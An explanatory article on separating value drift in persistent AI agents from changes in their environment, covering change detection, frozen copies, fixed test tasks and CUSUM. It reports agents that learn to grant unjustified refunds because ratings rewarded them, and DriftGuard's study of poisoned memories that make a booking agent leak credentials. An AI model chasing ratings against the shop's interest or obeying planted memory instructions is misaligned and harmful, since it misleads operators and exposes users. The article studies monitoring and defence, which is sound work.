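# Separating value drift in persistent agents from changes in their environment

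## The question, the terms and an example

A persistent agent is an AI system that works over many sessions and carries memory, learned skills or updated weights from one to the next. Companies use such agents to answer customers and write code, and someone has to check that the work stays good. Sequential change detection, a branch of statistics that grew out of factory quality control, provides rules for deciding when the process behind a stream of data has changed, using each item as it arrives. An alarm from such a rule doesn't show what changed. Performance may drop because the agent's environment changed or because the agent did, and a change in the agent may or may not be a change in its values.

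For example, an online shop might use a customer-service agent with a memory to handle 200 requests a day about refunds, missing parcels and changes of address. A grader (a person, a program or another model) marks each result right or wrong, and the marks in order of arrival form the error stream. For months, about 10% of the results are wrong, or 20 a day. Then the rate rises to 15%, or 30 a day.

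The environment may have changed, for example because the shop revised its rules or a courier changed its tracking page. The agent itself may have changed. The grader may have become stricter. If the grader is a language model, an unannounced update can make a healthy product look worse, as *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) points out. Or nothing may have changed, and the day's error count was high by chance. If the true error rate is 10% and errors are independent, a day with 30 or more errors happens by chance about once every two months. A whole week at 30 a day practically never does, unless errors come in clusters, as when one outage spoils forty requests. Several of these causes can act at once.

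### Environment, policy and values

The environment is everything outside the agent that affects its results: tasks, users, tools, data and rules. It includes the shop's order database, but not the agent's stored routines or its notes about customers. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines persistent agents by the state they retain, whether or not they run continuously. One of its examples is a customer-support agent that carries a case across many sessions. Its broad notion of state includes open commitments, permissions and cached credentials, any of which can shape the agent's next action.

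An agent's policy is the rule, explicit or not, by which it turns observations into actions. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, treat the policy as the product of a language model, a memory, a set of tools and a workflow. Changing any of these can change how the agent handles the same request.

The agent's values are how it ranks outcomes, as distinct from its skill and knowledge. This definition does not require the agent to have feelings. If the agent regularly takes extra steps to get a refund right when it could have closed the case at once, it ranks a correct refund above a quick closure. Value drift is a lasting change in such a ranking. If a customer talks the agent into one exception but the next customer gets the usual treatment, the agent's values have not drifted.

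Researchers define value drift in different ways. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) uses a five-point scale to compare a simulated persona's position on a value in its first two conversations with its position over the whole history. Under the stricter of two scoring schemes, 1.9% of the personas played by GPT-4o drifted, as did 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B. This method measures what a persona expresses in conversation, which is evidence about how it ranks its values but can change while the ranking stays the same. Experiments on goal drift, such as *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), count violated instructions.

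An agent's policy can change a lot while its values stay the same. Suppose the agent has a stored routine for refunds split between a gift card and a bank card. While tidying its memory, it shortens the routine and drops the step that checks the gift-card balance, so split refunds now go wrong. The agent still ranks a correct refund above a wrong one but has lost the skill to produce it. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) call the reinforcement of poor workflows "procedural drift" and warn that errors in stored procedures can cascade. Their paper is conceptual and does not report how often this happens.

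Stale knowledge has the same effect. The shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, and the agent goes on accepting returns on day 20 because its notes hold the old rule. This error also has two causes: the shop changed the rule, and the agent did not keep up with the change. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tests such situations with scenarios where a tool always holds the correct value while the memory holds an old one, and counts how often an agent answers with the old one. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) studies agents that act on an outdated version of a fact although the current one is in their context. It assigns a failure to this cause only after excluding the others, but the labels are still uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two judging passes agreed at 0.67 on one benchmark, and a judge from another model family agreed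 at only 0.37.

In the simplest case, an operator changes a setting. The agent could refund up to $100 without approval, and the operator lowers that limit to $50. The agent now hands over requests it used to settle, and a grader who counts a handover as a failure records more errors, even though the agent's ranking of outcomes hasn't changed.

Values can also change without any rise in error. Suppose the customer's rating serves as the grade, and the agent comes to rank a pleased customer above a correctly settled claim. It refunds people to whom the shop owes nothing, the ratings go up, and the error stream looks better. Shao and colleagues observed behaviour close to this when they simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, giving it ten test queries after every ten rounds. The safety of its answers changed little until round 60, when it dropped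 sharply. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. In a separate test, the team wrote 40 cases with prepared memories. Leading models followed the previously rewarded action, against the interest of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which the agent stores interactions that earned good feedback, retrieves similar ones later, and turns what worked once into a general strategy.

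It is less clear whether the ranking itself changed in these experiments. The agent may only have formed a false belief about what the shop wants. When Shao and colleagues told the models to treat memories as references and decide independently, the unsafe share fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, so at least part of the behaviour came from relying too heavily on stored examples.

Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that something changed, that the agent changed, and that the agent's values changed. Even when chance has been ruled out, a rise in the error stream supports only the first.

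### How an agent changes while its weights stay frozen

Many operators never retrain the model behind their agent, so its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. The agent can still change, and *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) measures by how much. Its benchmark, AgingBench, takes an agent through a long generated history of conversations, 50 sessions in the main experiments, and asks it questions with known answers at ten checkpoints. Many of the questions are the same at every checkpoint. They work as fixed test tasks, which are stored tasks that the current agent repeats at intervals with unchanged tools and data. A program scores the answers against a key, which rules out a drifting grader. The team tested ten memory systems in more than 400 runs and separated four ways in which agents get worse.

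Compression happens when summarising drops details to fit a limited memory, before anyone knows which ones a later question will need. The benchmark measures it as the share of facts missing from memory at the last checkpoint. Interference can happen even when nothing is missing, because similar entries pile up and the agent retrieves someone else's order number instead of the customer's. The benchmark measures this as the fall in accuracy on facts that the memory still holds. Revision failures occur when a fact has changed and the agent doesn't answer with the current version. Maintenance covers what operators do to the agent. In the experiments, this was a swap at session 30 of the model that writes the memory, measured by the extra loss of stored facts compared with a paired run without the swap.

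Losses with GPT-4o mini as the model inside each system, where 0 is no loss and 1 is total loss:

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Notebook that the model edits itself | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| Latest session plus a running summary | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.87 | −0.01 |

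A negative figure means that more facts survived with the swap than without it. No model writes the search system's store, so a swap cannot affect it.

None of these designs avoids every kind of loss, and a better model reduces only the losses that come from the model's own work. With the newer gpt-6-luna, the notebook's compression loss falls from 0.76 to 0.09, but the search system's interference loss stays at 0.37 because the index determines which passages the system retrieves. Some losses grow, including a loss in the running summary that rises from 0.88 to 0.97. Changing the model can also do more harm than months of use. When the team replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 as the writer of the running summary, the share of stored facts still in memory at session 50 was 64 percentage points lower than in the paired run. Models also fail at questions that require bookkeeping, even with the whole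 history in context. After 30 versions of a fact, gpt-6-luna named the current version correctly 83% of the time but gave the correct number of versions only 6% of the time.

The decline can also be abrupt. In one run, a user mentions a favourite cosmetics brand in session 4. By session 8, the notebook kept by GPT-4o mini describes the brand as a shop, and from session 12 the agent names the neighbour's brand when asked about the user's cosmetics. After session 24, a single update deletes 86 notes and leaves five. At session 50 the notebook is full again, and the agent names a brand that the user's old roommate likes. In an error stream, the update after session 24 would look much like a sudden event in the outside world.

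The histories in AgingBench are synthetic, most of the answers are names or numbers, and nobody has yet checked the four mechanisms against records from deployed agents. The benchmark may understate the losses in real work, since accuracy fell further when Zhu and colleagues turned the same questions into tasks that depended on the remembered fact. AgingBench shows that an agent with frozen weights can change a lot, but it does not measure values, because all four measures concern what the agent can recall. An agent that has forgotten a customer's delivery instructions may still rank outcomes exactly as it did on the first day.

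*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a 42% fall in task success for drifting systems, from 87.3% to 50.6%, and a threefold rise in human interventions. These figures are projections from simulation and should not be used to estimate how fast a real agent declines. Rath modelled 847 workflows on the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models and generated the correctness labels from task specifications. The results are labelled "projected", but the list of limitations mentions 18-month observation windows and data from financial services, which a hurried reader could mistake for field data. The rise in human interventions is also partly built in, because the index Rath uses to separate drifting from stable systems includes the rate of human intervention. Lam and colleagues already cite the paper in support of procedural drift.

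### Watching results as they arrive

Whoever monitors the shop's agent sees results one at a time and must decide after each one whether to raise an alarm or wait for more. Typically, a rule keeps a running score that stays low while results look normal and climbs when they look bad, and the alarm goes off once the score passes a threshold. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the effect of the threshold with an artificial series whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would allow a faster reaction, but it sets off a false alarm at observation 112.

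A false alarm is an alarm raised when the monitored quantity has not changed. The average run length is the mean number of observations before a false alarm. For the shop, an average run length of 6,000 requests means an average of one false alarm every 30 days, though a particular one may come on the second day. Detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm for it. If the shop's error rate rises from 10% to 15%, a delay of 400 requests, or two days, means about 20 additional wrong results. For a given rule, a higher threshold lengthens both the average run length and the delay.

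If the grader has become stricter, the error stream has changed, and an alarm is correct. An engineer who then blames the agent and rolls back a healthy system has made a misattribution, which means assigning the wrong cause to a correct alarm. Statisticians call this false isolation, and Warner and Fellouris (2022), in *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum*, measure it as the probability of naming the wrong kind of change, given that the alarm was not false. This probability needs its own limit, because a rule that rarely raises false alarms and detects changes quickly can still often name the wrong cause. Some established procedures name the wrong cause especially often when the change comes long after monitoring began, because old data distort the diagnosis. The procedures also choose from a fixed list of possible changes, so they cannot identify a cause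 that is not on the list.

In machine learning, concept drift is a change over time in the data a model receives. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) makes the usual distinction between real drift, in which the right answer for a given input changes, and virtual drift, in which the mix of inputs changes. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) illustrates virtual drift with a weather model that starts to receive winter data while the link between conditions and weather stays the same. In the shop, a December rush of questions about late parcels is virtual drift. The shorter return period is real drift, because a request on day 20 that should have been approved last month should be refused today. Both kinds of drift can happen together.

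Real drift is harder to see. Detecting it typically requires labelled data, according to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026). Customers may word their return requests just as before, so only a grader who knows the new rule can tell that the old answer is now wrong. Either kind of drift can arrive suddenly, build up slowly or come back with the seasons. Nonstationarity is the condition in which the statistical behaviour of the data keeps changing, even without any single event.

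These terms describe the data and leave out changes in the agent itself. If the agent's notebook loses 86 notes overnight, the requests and the right answers stay the same. For deployed language models, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) extends the idea of drift to include changes in the model, the retrieval system, the tools and the rules for refusing requests, any of which can move the same monitored score.

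## Why a rising error rate does not name its cause, and what to record instead

Let L(A, W) be the share of tasks that agent A gets wrong in environment W, with the grader held constant. The shop starts with agent A₀ in environment W₀, and L(A₀, W₀) is 10%. One night the agent shortens its refund routine and becomes A₁, and the error rate rises to L(A₁, W₀) = 15%. In a different history, the agent stays the same but the courier redesigns its tracking page that night, and the error rate rises to L(A₀, W₁) = 15%. If errors are independent, each result in both histories has a 10% chance of being wrong before that night and a 15% chance afterwards, so the two error streams have the same probability distribution.

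A rule that uses only the error stream therefore attributes the rise to the agent equally often in both histories. If it does so in 90% of cases where the agent changed, it also does so in 90% of cases where only the courier's page changed. A Bayesian calculation has the same limitation, because the results are equally likely under either cause, and even a million of them would not change the odds between the two. More data would show more precisely when the rate rose and by how much. Statisticians say that the cause is not identifiable from such data. The operator may still guess correctly because the courier sent a notice, but the notice is not part of the error stream.

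Real changes rarely match so exactly, but in published cases the shape of a decline still doesn't show whether the environment or the agent caused it. Sudden drops can have either cause. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a rule change in the environment immediately cut accuracy by an average of 26.9 points across the six models that had been doing better than chance. By the last two batches of tasks, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. The agent in AgingBench whose notebook lost 86 notes in one update also changed abruptly and permanently. Slow declines can also have either cause. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents' stored skills, describes how changing tools and data formats can gradually break a skill that nobody has modified. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that agents gradually lost old abilities as they adapted to new tasks.

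Logging the requests along with the grades doesn't show whether the agent or its environment changed. *GLOVE* (2026) includes a simulated web shop in which the meaning of "warm color" changes from yellow to red, while the instructions and the pages stay the same. The log then shows familiar requests and more failures, just as it would if the agent had garbled its own note about colors.

### A detector that assumes a fixed policy

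Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, look for drift in the agent's path rather than its results. Their first agent crosses a maze of 25 cells. Each move takes it to the intended cell with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. Lee and Shim change the environment by adding random noise to these probabilities. They record 1,000 runs from start to goal and compare the sequence of visited cells with the best route. Four of their ten measures are based on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions or substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Two of those four also allow swaps of neighbouring cells. The other six look at matching cells, shared parts or how closely the two sequences align. Lee and Shim then use a statistical test to check whether the average measurement has changed.

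Three of the ten measures detected all eight changed settings and raised no false alarms in ten comparisons without a change. The weakest detected five. But a larger change does not always produce a higher score. With a fixed choice of move in each cell, the average Levenshtein distance (a standard edit distance) was 2.65 without noise, 2.19 at noise level 0.2 and 3.05 at level 0.3.

In the maze, a different path indicates a different environment only because Lee and Shim keep the policy fixed. The probability of going from cell s to cell s′ is

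P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses move a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this move leads to s′. The path depends on the policy and the maze only through this sum, and different pairs can give the same sum. Suppose the policy always chooses "right" in an inner cell. The agent then goes right 80% of the time, and up or down 10% of the time each. If the policy starts choosing "down" in half the cases, the agent goes right 45% of the time, down 45%, up 5% and left 5%. A maze in which the move "right" had become unreliable in just this way would produce the same four percentages with the old policy. None of the ten measures could separate the two cases, because the paths would have the same distribution.

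A log of the chosen moves would distinguish the two cases, since the agent chooses "down" half the time in one and never in the other. This works in the maze because the agent's choice depends only on its cell, and it passes through the same cells repeatedly. The shop's agent acts on a long context of requests, notes and tool output that almost never recurs exactly. If it approves fewer refunds in January than in November, its policy or the requests may have changed. To find out which, the operator has to deliberately put the agent in the same situation twice.

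In Lee and Shim's other experiment, a program balances a pole on a moving cart, and the policy is no longer fixed. They vary the gravity and the length of the pole, and train a new neural network for each setting until its performance settles. Then they compare the old network under the old setting with the new network under the new one. Two of the measures classified all 28 comparisons correctly, 14 with a change and 14 without. But in each of the 14 changed pairs, both the agent and the environment changed, so the perfect score shows only that the combined system behaves differently. Running the old network under the new gravity would have shown how much of the difference came from the gravity.

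### Records that respond to one cause

To tell the two causes apart, the operator can hold one part of L(A, W) constant while the other varies. This requires recording two error streams in addition to the live one, L(Aₜ, Wₜ), where t is the current date. The first, L(Aₜ, W₀), comes from running the current agent on fixed test tasks and responds to changes in the agent. The second, L(A₀, Wₜ), comes from running a frozen copy of the agent on current tasks and responds to changes in the environment.

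Running the frozen copy on the fixed test tasks from time to time is also useful, because L(A₀, W₀) should stay constant apart from chance variation. If it changes by more than that, the measurement setup has changed, perhaps because the provider updated the model or the grader became stricter. A set of human-labelled items can check the grader. The agent's own account of whether it has changed cannot replace these records, since whatever altered the agent may have altered its account too.

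*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this plan. Its agents trade in markets made from real cryptocurrency data and simulations. In each of 1,800 task streams, an agent has five opportunities to update its memory or skills, while the underlying model and the tools stay the same. Before the first update and after each one, the team freezes the agent's state and tests a read-only copy on separate tasks, so that the agent cannot learn from the test. The team compares the copy's score with that of an agent that went through the same stream without updating, and with the same copy's score when its stored material is switched off.

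Both comparisons are necessary. On tasks similar to those it had learned from, SkillOpt scored 0.763 higher than the agent that never updated, but switching off its learned skills did not lower its score, so the skills did not explain the gain. SkillBoost gained 1.597, and its score dropped by 1.238 without its skills. Switching off memory can also show that the memory is hurting performance. *Hippo* (2026) reports that agents that keep adding experience without consolidating it can end up worse than agents with no memory.

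The agent that never updates also shows how much apparent decline comes from chance. Lin and colleagues measure forgetting as the drop in score between two checkpoints and count any rise as zero, so random variation alone produces an average loss above zero, even in an agent that stores nothing. After subtracting the non-updating agent's loss, they found that eight of the nine other configurations showed less forgetting than that agent. An operator who looked only at raw drops could easily mistake noise for forgetting.

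A frozen copy is only as good as what the operator saved, and each part can fail in its own way:

| Part | What to store | What breaks the record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file itself or, for a rented model, the exact version | The provider updates, compresses or withdraws the model |
| Memory | All notes, learned skills and workflows, and the search index | The copy writes new notes, or test tasks enter the live agent's memory |
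| Prompt | The full text, including tool descriptions and inserted dates | A template or the provider adds text that the operator doesn't see |
| Tools | For test tasks, recorded data and replies; for the frozen copy, its own routines | The agent makes a call with no recorded reply, or the copy's actions have real effects |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limits, random seed | The same settings still give different outputs |

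Weights are the hardest part for operators who reach a model through a provider's interface. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes that may happen behind such an interface, including fine-tuning, storing the weights at lower precision, replacing the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it, and changing the system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that repeatedly sends the same input, requests a single token (a word or part of a word), and averages the log probabilities that the model assigns to the possible tokens. A shift in these averages reveals a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The check shows that the frozen copy has changed, but it can't restore the old model.

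The fixed test tasks must use recordings of the tools, because otherwise a change at the courier would affect the stream that is supposed to show only changes in the agent. The frozen copy must use the live tools, because outside tools are part of the environment. If the courier changes its interface and an old skill stops working, the copy's errors should rise.

The frozen copy must not send a customer a second refund, though, so its actions have to run in a sandbox, an isolated imitation of the real system. In a longer conversation, the customer also replies to the live agent's messages and not the copy's, so from the second exchange on, the conversation doesn't fit what the copy said. The operator can avoid this by sending a small random share of new requests only to the copy, but those customers are then served by an outdated agent.

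Storing the sampling settings reduces random variation but doesn't remove it. Chauvin and colleagues note that even log probabilities usually differ between identical calls. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that the share of distinct outputs among repeated runs was as low as 0.09 at temperature 0, the setting with the least deliberate randomness. At temperature 0.7 it reached 1.0, meaning that every output was different. The operator should therefore run each test task several times and compare error rates, because a single changed answer could be random variation.

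### Dividing a rise between agent and environment

Suppose the shop has kept all these records for six months and finds the following error rates:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 10% | 13% |
| New agent | 12% | 18% |

The live error rate has risen by 8 points, from 10% to 18%. Running the new agent on the old tasks shows that the change in the agent alone accounts for 2 of those points, and running the frozen copy on the new tasks shows that the change in the environment alone accounts for 3. The remaining 3 points, which statisticians call the interaction, appear only when the new agent works on the new tasks.

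The gift-card example shows how an interaction can arise. The new agent no longer checks the balance before a split refund. Such refunds are rare in the old tasks, so the omission causes few errors. Then the shop runs a gift-card promotion and split refunds become common. The old agent does somewhat worse on the new requests than on the old ones, but the new agent fails at many of them because it skips the balance check.

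These 3 points can't be attributed to either change alone, because undoing either one removes them. If the operator restores the old agent, the error rate falls 5 points, from 18% to 13%. If the shop could restore the old environment, the error rate would fall 6 points, to 12%. These drops add up to 11 points, although the error rate rose by only 8, because both include the interaction. The split also depends on the order of the calculation, because the interaction is assigned to whichever change is counted second. Counting the agent first attributes 2 points to the agent and 6 to the environment, while counting the environment first attributes 5 to the agent and 3 to the environment.

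The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each change's contribution over all possible orders of applying the changes. It gives the agent (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5 points and the environment (3 + 6) / 2 = 4.5, which splits the interaction equally. The equal split is a convention, and no data could show that it is right. For someone deciding whether to roll the agent back, the relevant figure is the 5 points that the rollback would save.

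The size of the interaction depends on whether two separate causes are assumed to add to the error rate or multiply it. If they multiply it, the expected result is 10% × 1.2 × 1.3 = 15.6%, and only 2.4 points remain unexplained. The interaction is also the least certain of the figures, because it combines the errors of all four cells. With 1,000 independent tasks in each cell, its standard error is about 2.1 points, so an interaction of 3 points could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 4,600 tasks per cell. Giving both agents the same tasks usually lowers both the standard error and the number of tasks needed.

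The operator can divide the environment's 3 points further. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits a fixed algorithm's change in performance into a part due to virtual drift (a change in the mix of inputs) and a part due to real drift (a change in the right answers). Suppose the frozen copy used to get 5% of simple requests and 30% of returns wrong, and returns made up a fifth of all requests, so its overall error rate was 10%. Now returns make up a quarter of requests, and after a change of rules the copy gets 37% of them wrong, so its overall error rate is 13%. With the new mix and the old rules, the rate would have been 11.25%, so the mix accounts for 1.25 points and the rules for 1.75.

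Singh and colleagues always change the mix first. Changing the rules first would attribute 1.6 points to the mix and 1.4 to the rules, so this split also depends on the order. Their method also tests whether performance has declined by more than a chosen amount in any sufficiently large subgroup, since a small average change can hide a serious decline for some customers.

### Finding the cause inside the agent

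The fixed test tasks show that the agent changed, but the cause could lie in its weights, memory, prompt, stored routines or settings. To locate it, the operator can restore the old version of one component at a time. If the new agent's error rate on the old tasks returns from 12% to 10% with its old memory, the relevant change is in the memory. The operator can then narrow it down by restoring only some of the old notes at a time.

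*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for single memories. It defines memory drift as a misleading or maliciously planted memory altering what the agent does, whether or not the agent's values have changed. In one example, a flight-booking agent retrieves five memories before paying. One contains an attacker's payment address but looks like routine advice, while a harmless one looks suspicious by the usual measures. Only neutralising the memory with the attacker's address stops the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

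To measure the effect of a memory, the team restores the agent to its state just before an action and runs the rest of the task twice, starting with the same model, tool state, environment and random seed. One run uses the memories as retrieved. For the other, a language model rewrites a single memory to remove suspected harmful instructions while keeping its harmless facts. The team then records whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a rule violation or turned a failed task into a success. It repeats each pair of runs three times and takes the majority result.

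Attributing a difference to the chosen memory assumes that the rewrite changes only that memory and that the replay reproduces how the agent and its tools would really have behaved. Pan and colleagues discard pairs in which the rewrite failed to remove the suspected mechanism or damaged the task, so their conclusions hold for the pairs they kept.

Replaying the rest of the task for every memory before every action is too slow for a live service. The team therefore trained a smaller model, DriftGuard, to predict the results of the paired runs from what is known before the action. They tested it on three collections of poisoned memories, using a score that for random guessing roughly equals the share of memories that are harmful. On the hardest collection, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, random guessing scored 0.04, the best general-purpose model 0.13 and DriftGuard 0.24. With false alarms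 allowed on 10% of the harmless memories, DriftGuard found 55% of the harmful ones.

DriftGuard worked better as a defence than this modest score might suggest. On one benchmark, instructions in memory that openly tried to hijack the agent succeeded in 46.7% of cases without protection and 5.3% with it. Task completion rose from 47.7% to 77.3%. DriftGuard added about 1.5 seconds per task, while direct replay took roughly 20 times as long.

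An operator who investigates a decline after the fact can usually run the replays and doesn't need the prediction. Repeating the replays is worthwhile up to a point. On another of the collections, three repetitions instead of one raised the detection score from 0.58 to 0.61, and further repetitions didn't improve it.

Changing one memory at a time misses combinations, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. If two notes contain the same wrong rule, neutralising either one changes nothing, so neither appears to be a cause. If two notes do harm only together, each appears to be the whole cause. The same problem applies to whole components. Five components, each with an old and a new version, allow 32 combinations, and few operators will test them all. DriftGuard's evidence also comes from planted attacks, and a memory that has degraded through ordinary use may contain no single harmful note.

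### Separating the causes without a frozen copy

Sometimes nobody saved the old agent, so the new one can't be compared with it. Two closely related papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, *Decomposing Representation Drift via Interventions* and the fuller *Causal Analysis of Representation Drift for Robust Deployment*, try to use a causal model instead. They study a model's representations, the internal numbers it computes from an input. These numbers can shift because the inputs have changed or because an update has changed how the model computes them.

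The method in these papers treats the part of the model that computes the representations as one variable in a causal diagram. It uses data to estimate how the representations would shift if only the environment changed and how they would shift if only the model did. This doesn't require running the same inputs through the model before and after the update. The papers include a proof that the estimates approach the correct values as data accumulate, provided the assumptions hold.

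The split is well defined only under a condition that the papers call relative identifiability. Their experiments support the condition, but each new system has to meet it too. The method relies on this condition and an assumed causal diagram instead of direct comparison with a frozen copy, so a wrong assumption can attribute the drift to the wrong cause. The fuller paper also finds that the result depends on the order of successive updates, so it averages over orders, as the Shapley value does.

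The method is of limited use to the shop. An operator who rents a model normally has no access to its representations. The method also breaks a shift in those representations into parts, while the operator wants to explain errors. The papers bound how much performance can change for a given shift, but a large shift can leave every answer the same. A frozen copy is easier to interpret, and saving one before it is needed takes little effort.

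### Correct learning also moves the test results

The main objection to fixed test tasks is that a persistent agent is supposed to learn, and learning also changes its answers to old tasks. After the shop shortens its return period to 14 days, a good agent refuses returns on day 20. If a fixed test task contains such a return and the answer key still lists "approve", the agent's error rate on those tasks rises because it learned the new rule.

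Part of Lin and colleagues' benchmark tests this situation. An agent first sees three tasks under one market rule, then two under a changed rule. The team tests it on a hidden task under the new rule before it has seen the change and after each of the two new tasks. The best method improved on the non-updating agent by 0.471 after one new task and by 0.716 after two. SkillOpt did worse than the non-updating agent by 0.584 after one and better by 0.414 after two, while a method based on written reflections did worse both times. No method adapted reliably. An agent that did adapt would abandon the old rule, so its score would fall on a test set that contained only old tasks.

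Learning can also damage old abilities that the agent still needs. Yu and colleagues explain this simply. Suppose no small change would improve the agent on the old tasks, and it takes a small step of size η in the direction g that improves the new ones. The loss on the old tasks then rises by about (η²/2) gᵀHg, where H describes how sharply that loss increases in each direction. The damage therefore depends on how sensitive the old tasks are to a change in the direction of the step. The formula assumes that the agent can change smoothly, which fits adjusting weights better than deleting a note.

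In one experiment, an agent rewrote its own workflow to handle complex airline, retail and telecom requests. Afterwards it solved 41.8% of the older, simple requests, while a version that had to preserve its earlier behaviour solved 52.8%. The constrained version also solved more of the complex requests, 33.4% against 23.9%. The unconstrained agent had kept adding checks until its workflow rejected valid actions, so its poor result on the simple requests reflected a loss of skill rather than a change in its values.

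Including the applicable return rule in each stored test task can remove part of the ambiguity. The correct answer then no longer depends on which rule the agent learned last, and an agent that follows its memory instead of the stated rule makes a real error. The operator can also grade old answers under both the old and the new rule, and add a new set of test tasks after every known change while keeping the earlier sets.

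Even then, a change in results on the fixed tasks shows only that the agent changed, not why it changed or whether its values did. The environment may have prompted the change, as when a customer's high rating teaches the agent to grant unjustified refunds. And if the agent refuses a return on day 20 that the task's rule allows, it may be applying the 14-day rule from memory, have miscounted the days, or have come to rank the shop's savings above the customer's claim.

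## Choosing a change detector and limiting its false alarms

The live results, the fixed test tasks and the frozen copy each produce a stream of right and wrong answers. For each stream, the operator has to choose a detection rule and the kind of limit on false alarms that the rule should guarantee.

### Why an ordinary 5% test fails

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with repeated testing. If the shop tests each day's 200 results against its usual error rate of 10%, it gets a false alarm about every 20 days and has a 79% chance of at least one within 30 days.

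False alarms still accumulate if we pool all results since the start and test again after each new one, though more slowly because the tests overlap. With normally distributed data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten tests and 37% after a hundred. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper about online experiments, points out that this chance reaches 100% if testing can go on without limit. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. The largest deviations of the average, measured in standard errors, keep growing roughly as √(2 ln ln n) after n observations, so they eventually exceed any fixed cutoff.

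That function grows extremely slowly. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes the statistician Good, who for this reason considered the objection "theoretical rather than practical". Good's point applies to reaching a false alarm rate of 100%, but the rate is much too high long before that. In the simulations in *Always Valid Inference*, even a stopping rule that took statistical power into account had more than twice the intended rate at 10,000 observations, which the shop collects in 50 days. A common variant that tests only recent results raised false alarms on 75% of the change-free streams in one of Li's two datasets.

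The data alone may not reveal that a monitor tested repeatedly, according to the textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), so anyone judging the monitor has to ask how often it tests and what makes it stop.

### Two kinds of limit

Let T be the number of observations until the alarm if nothing ever changes. A lifetime limit requires P(T < ∞) ≤ α, which means the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. With α = 5%, at least 95% of monitors must never raise an alarm if nothing changes. A limit on the average run length requires E(T) ≥ b. With b = 10,000, the shop's false alarms come at least 50 days apart on average, but the monitor can still be certain to raise one eventually.

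The average run length usually suits an agent that runs for years, because someone investigates each alarm and restarts the monitor, and the shop can plan for about seven false alarms a year. A lifetime limit spreads one small allowance for false alarms over an unlimited time, so the monitor reacts more slowly the longer the agent has run without a change. This limit suits alarms that automatically trigger a disruptive action. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), for example, gives an automatic revert trigger for language-model systems a lifetime allowance of 5%.

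### CUSUM, step by step

Walter Shewhart's control chart, an early factory quality-control tool, evaluates each measurement on its own and can be slow to detect small changes. E. S. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from many measurements. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) derives CUSUM from likelihood ratios.

Suppose the shop wants to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%. An error is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 times as likely after the change as before, and a correct result is 0.85/0.90 = 0.944 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are +0.405 and −0.057. Adding the matching logarithm for each result gives a running sum that measures the evidence for a change. At an error rate of 10%, the average step is 0.10 × 0.405 − 0.90 × 0.057 = −0.011, so the sum tends to fall. At 15%, the average step is +0.012, so it tends to rise.

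After months of normal work, however, a plain sum would be so far below zero that it would take months to climb back. CUSUM therefore never lets the sum fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln L(xₙ)), starting from W₀ = 0,

where L(xₙ) is the likelihood ratio of the latest result. This is the same as trying every possible starting date for the change and keeping the one that fits best. The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold b. For ten requests, calculated with unrounded steps, the sum develops as follows:

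| Request | Result | Step | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | −0.057 | 0 |
| 2 | Wrong | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 3 | Right | −0.057 | 0.348 |
| 4 | Right | −0.057 | 0.291 |
| 5 | Wrong | +0.405 | 0.697 |
| 6 | Wrong | +0.405 | 1.102 |
| 7 | Right | −0.057 | 1.045 |
| 8 | Wrong | +0.405 | 1.450 |
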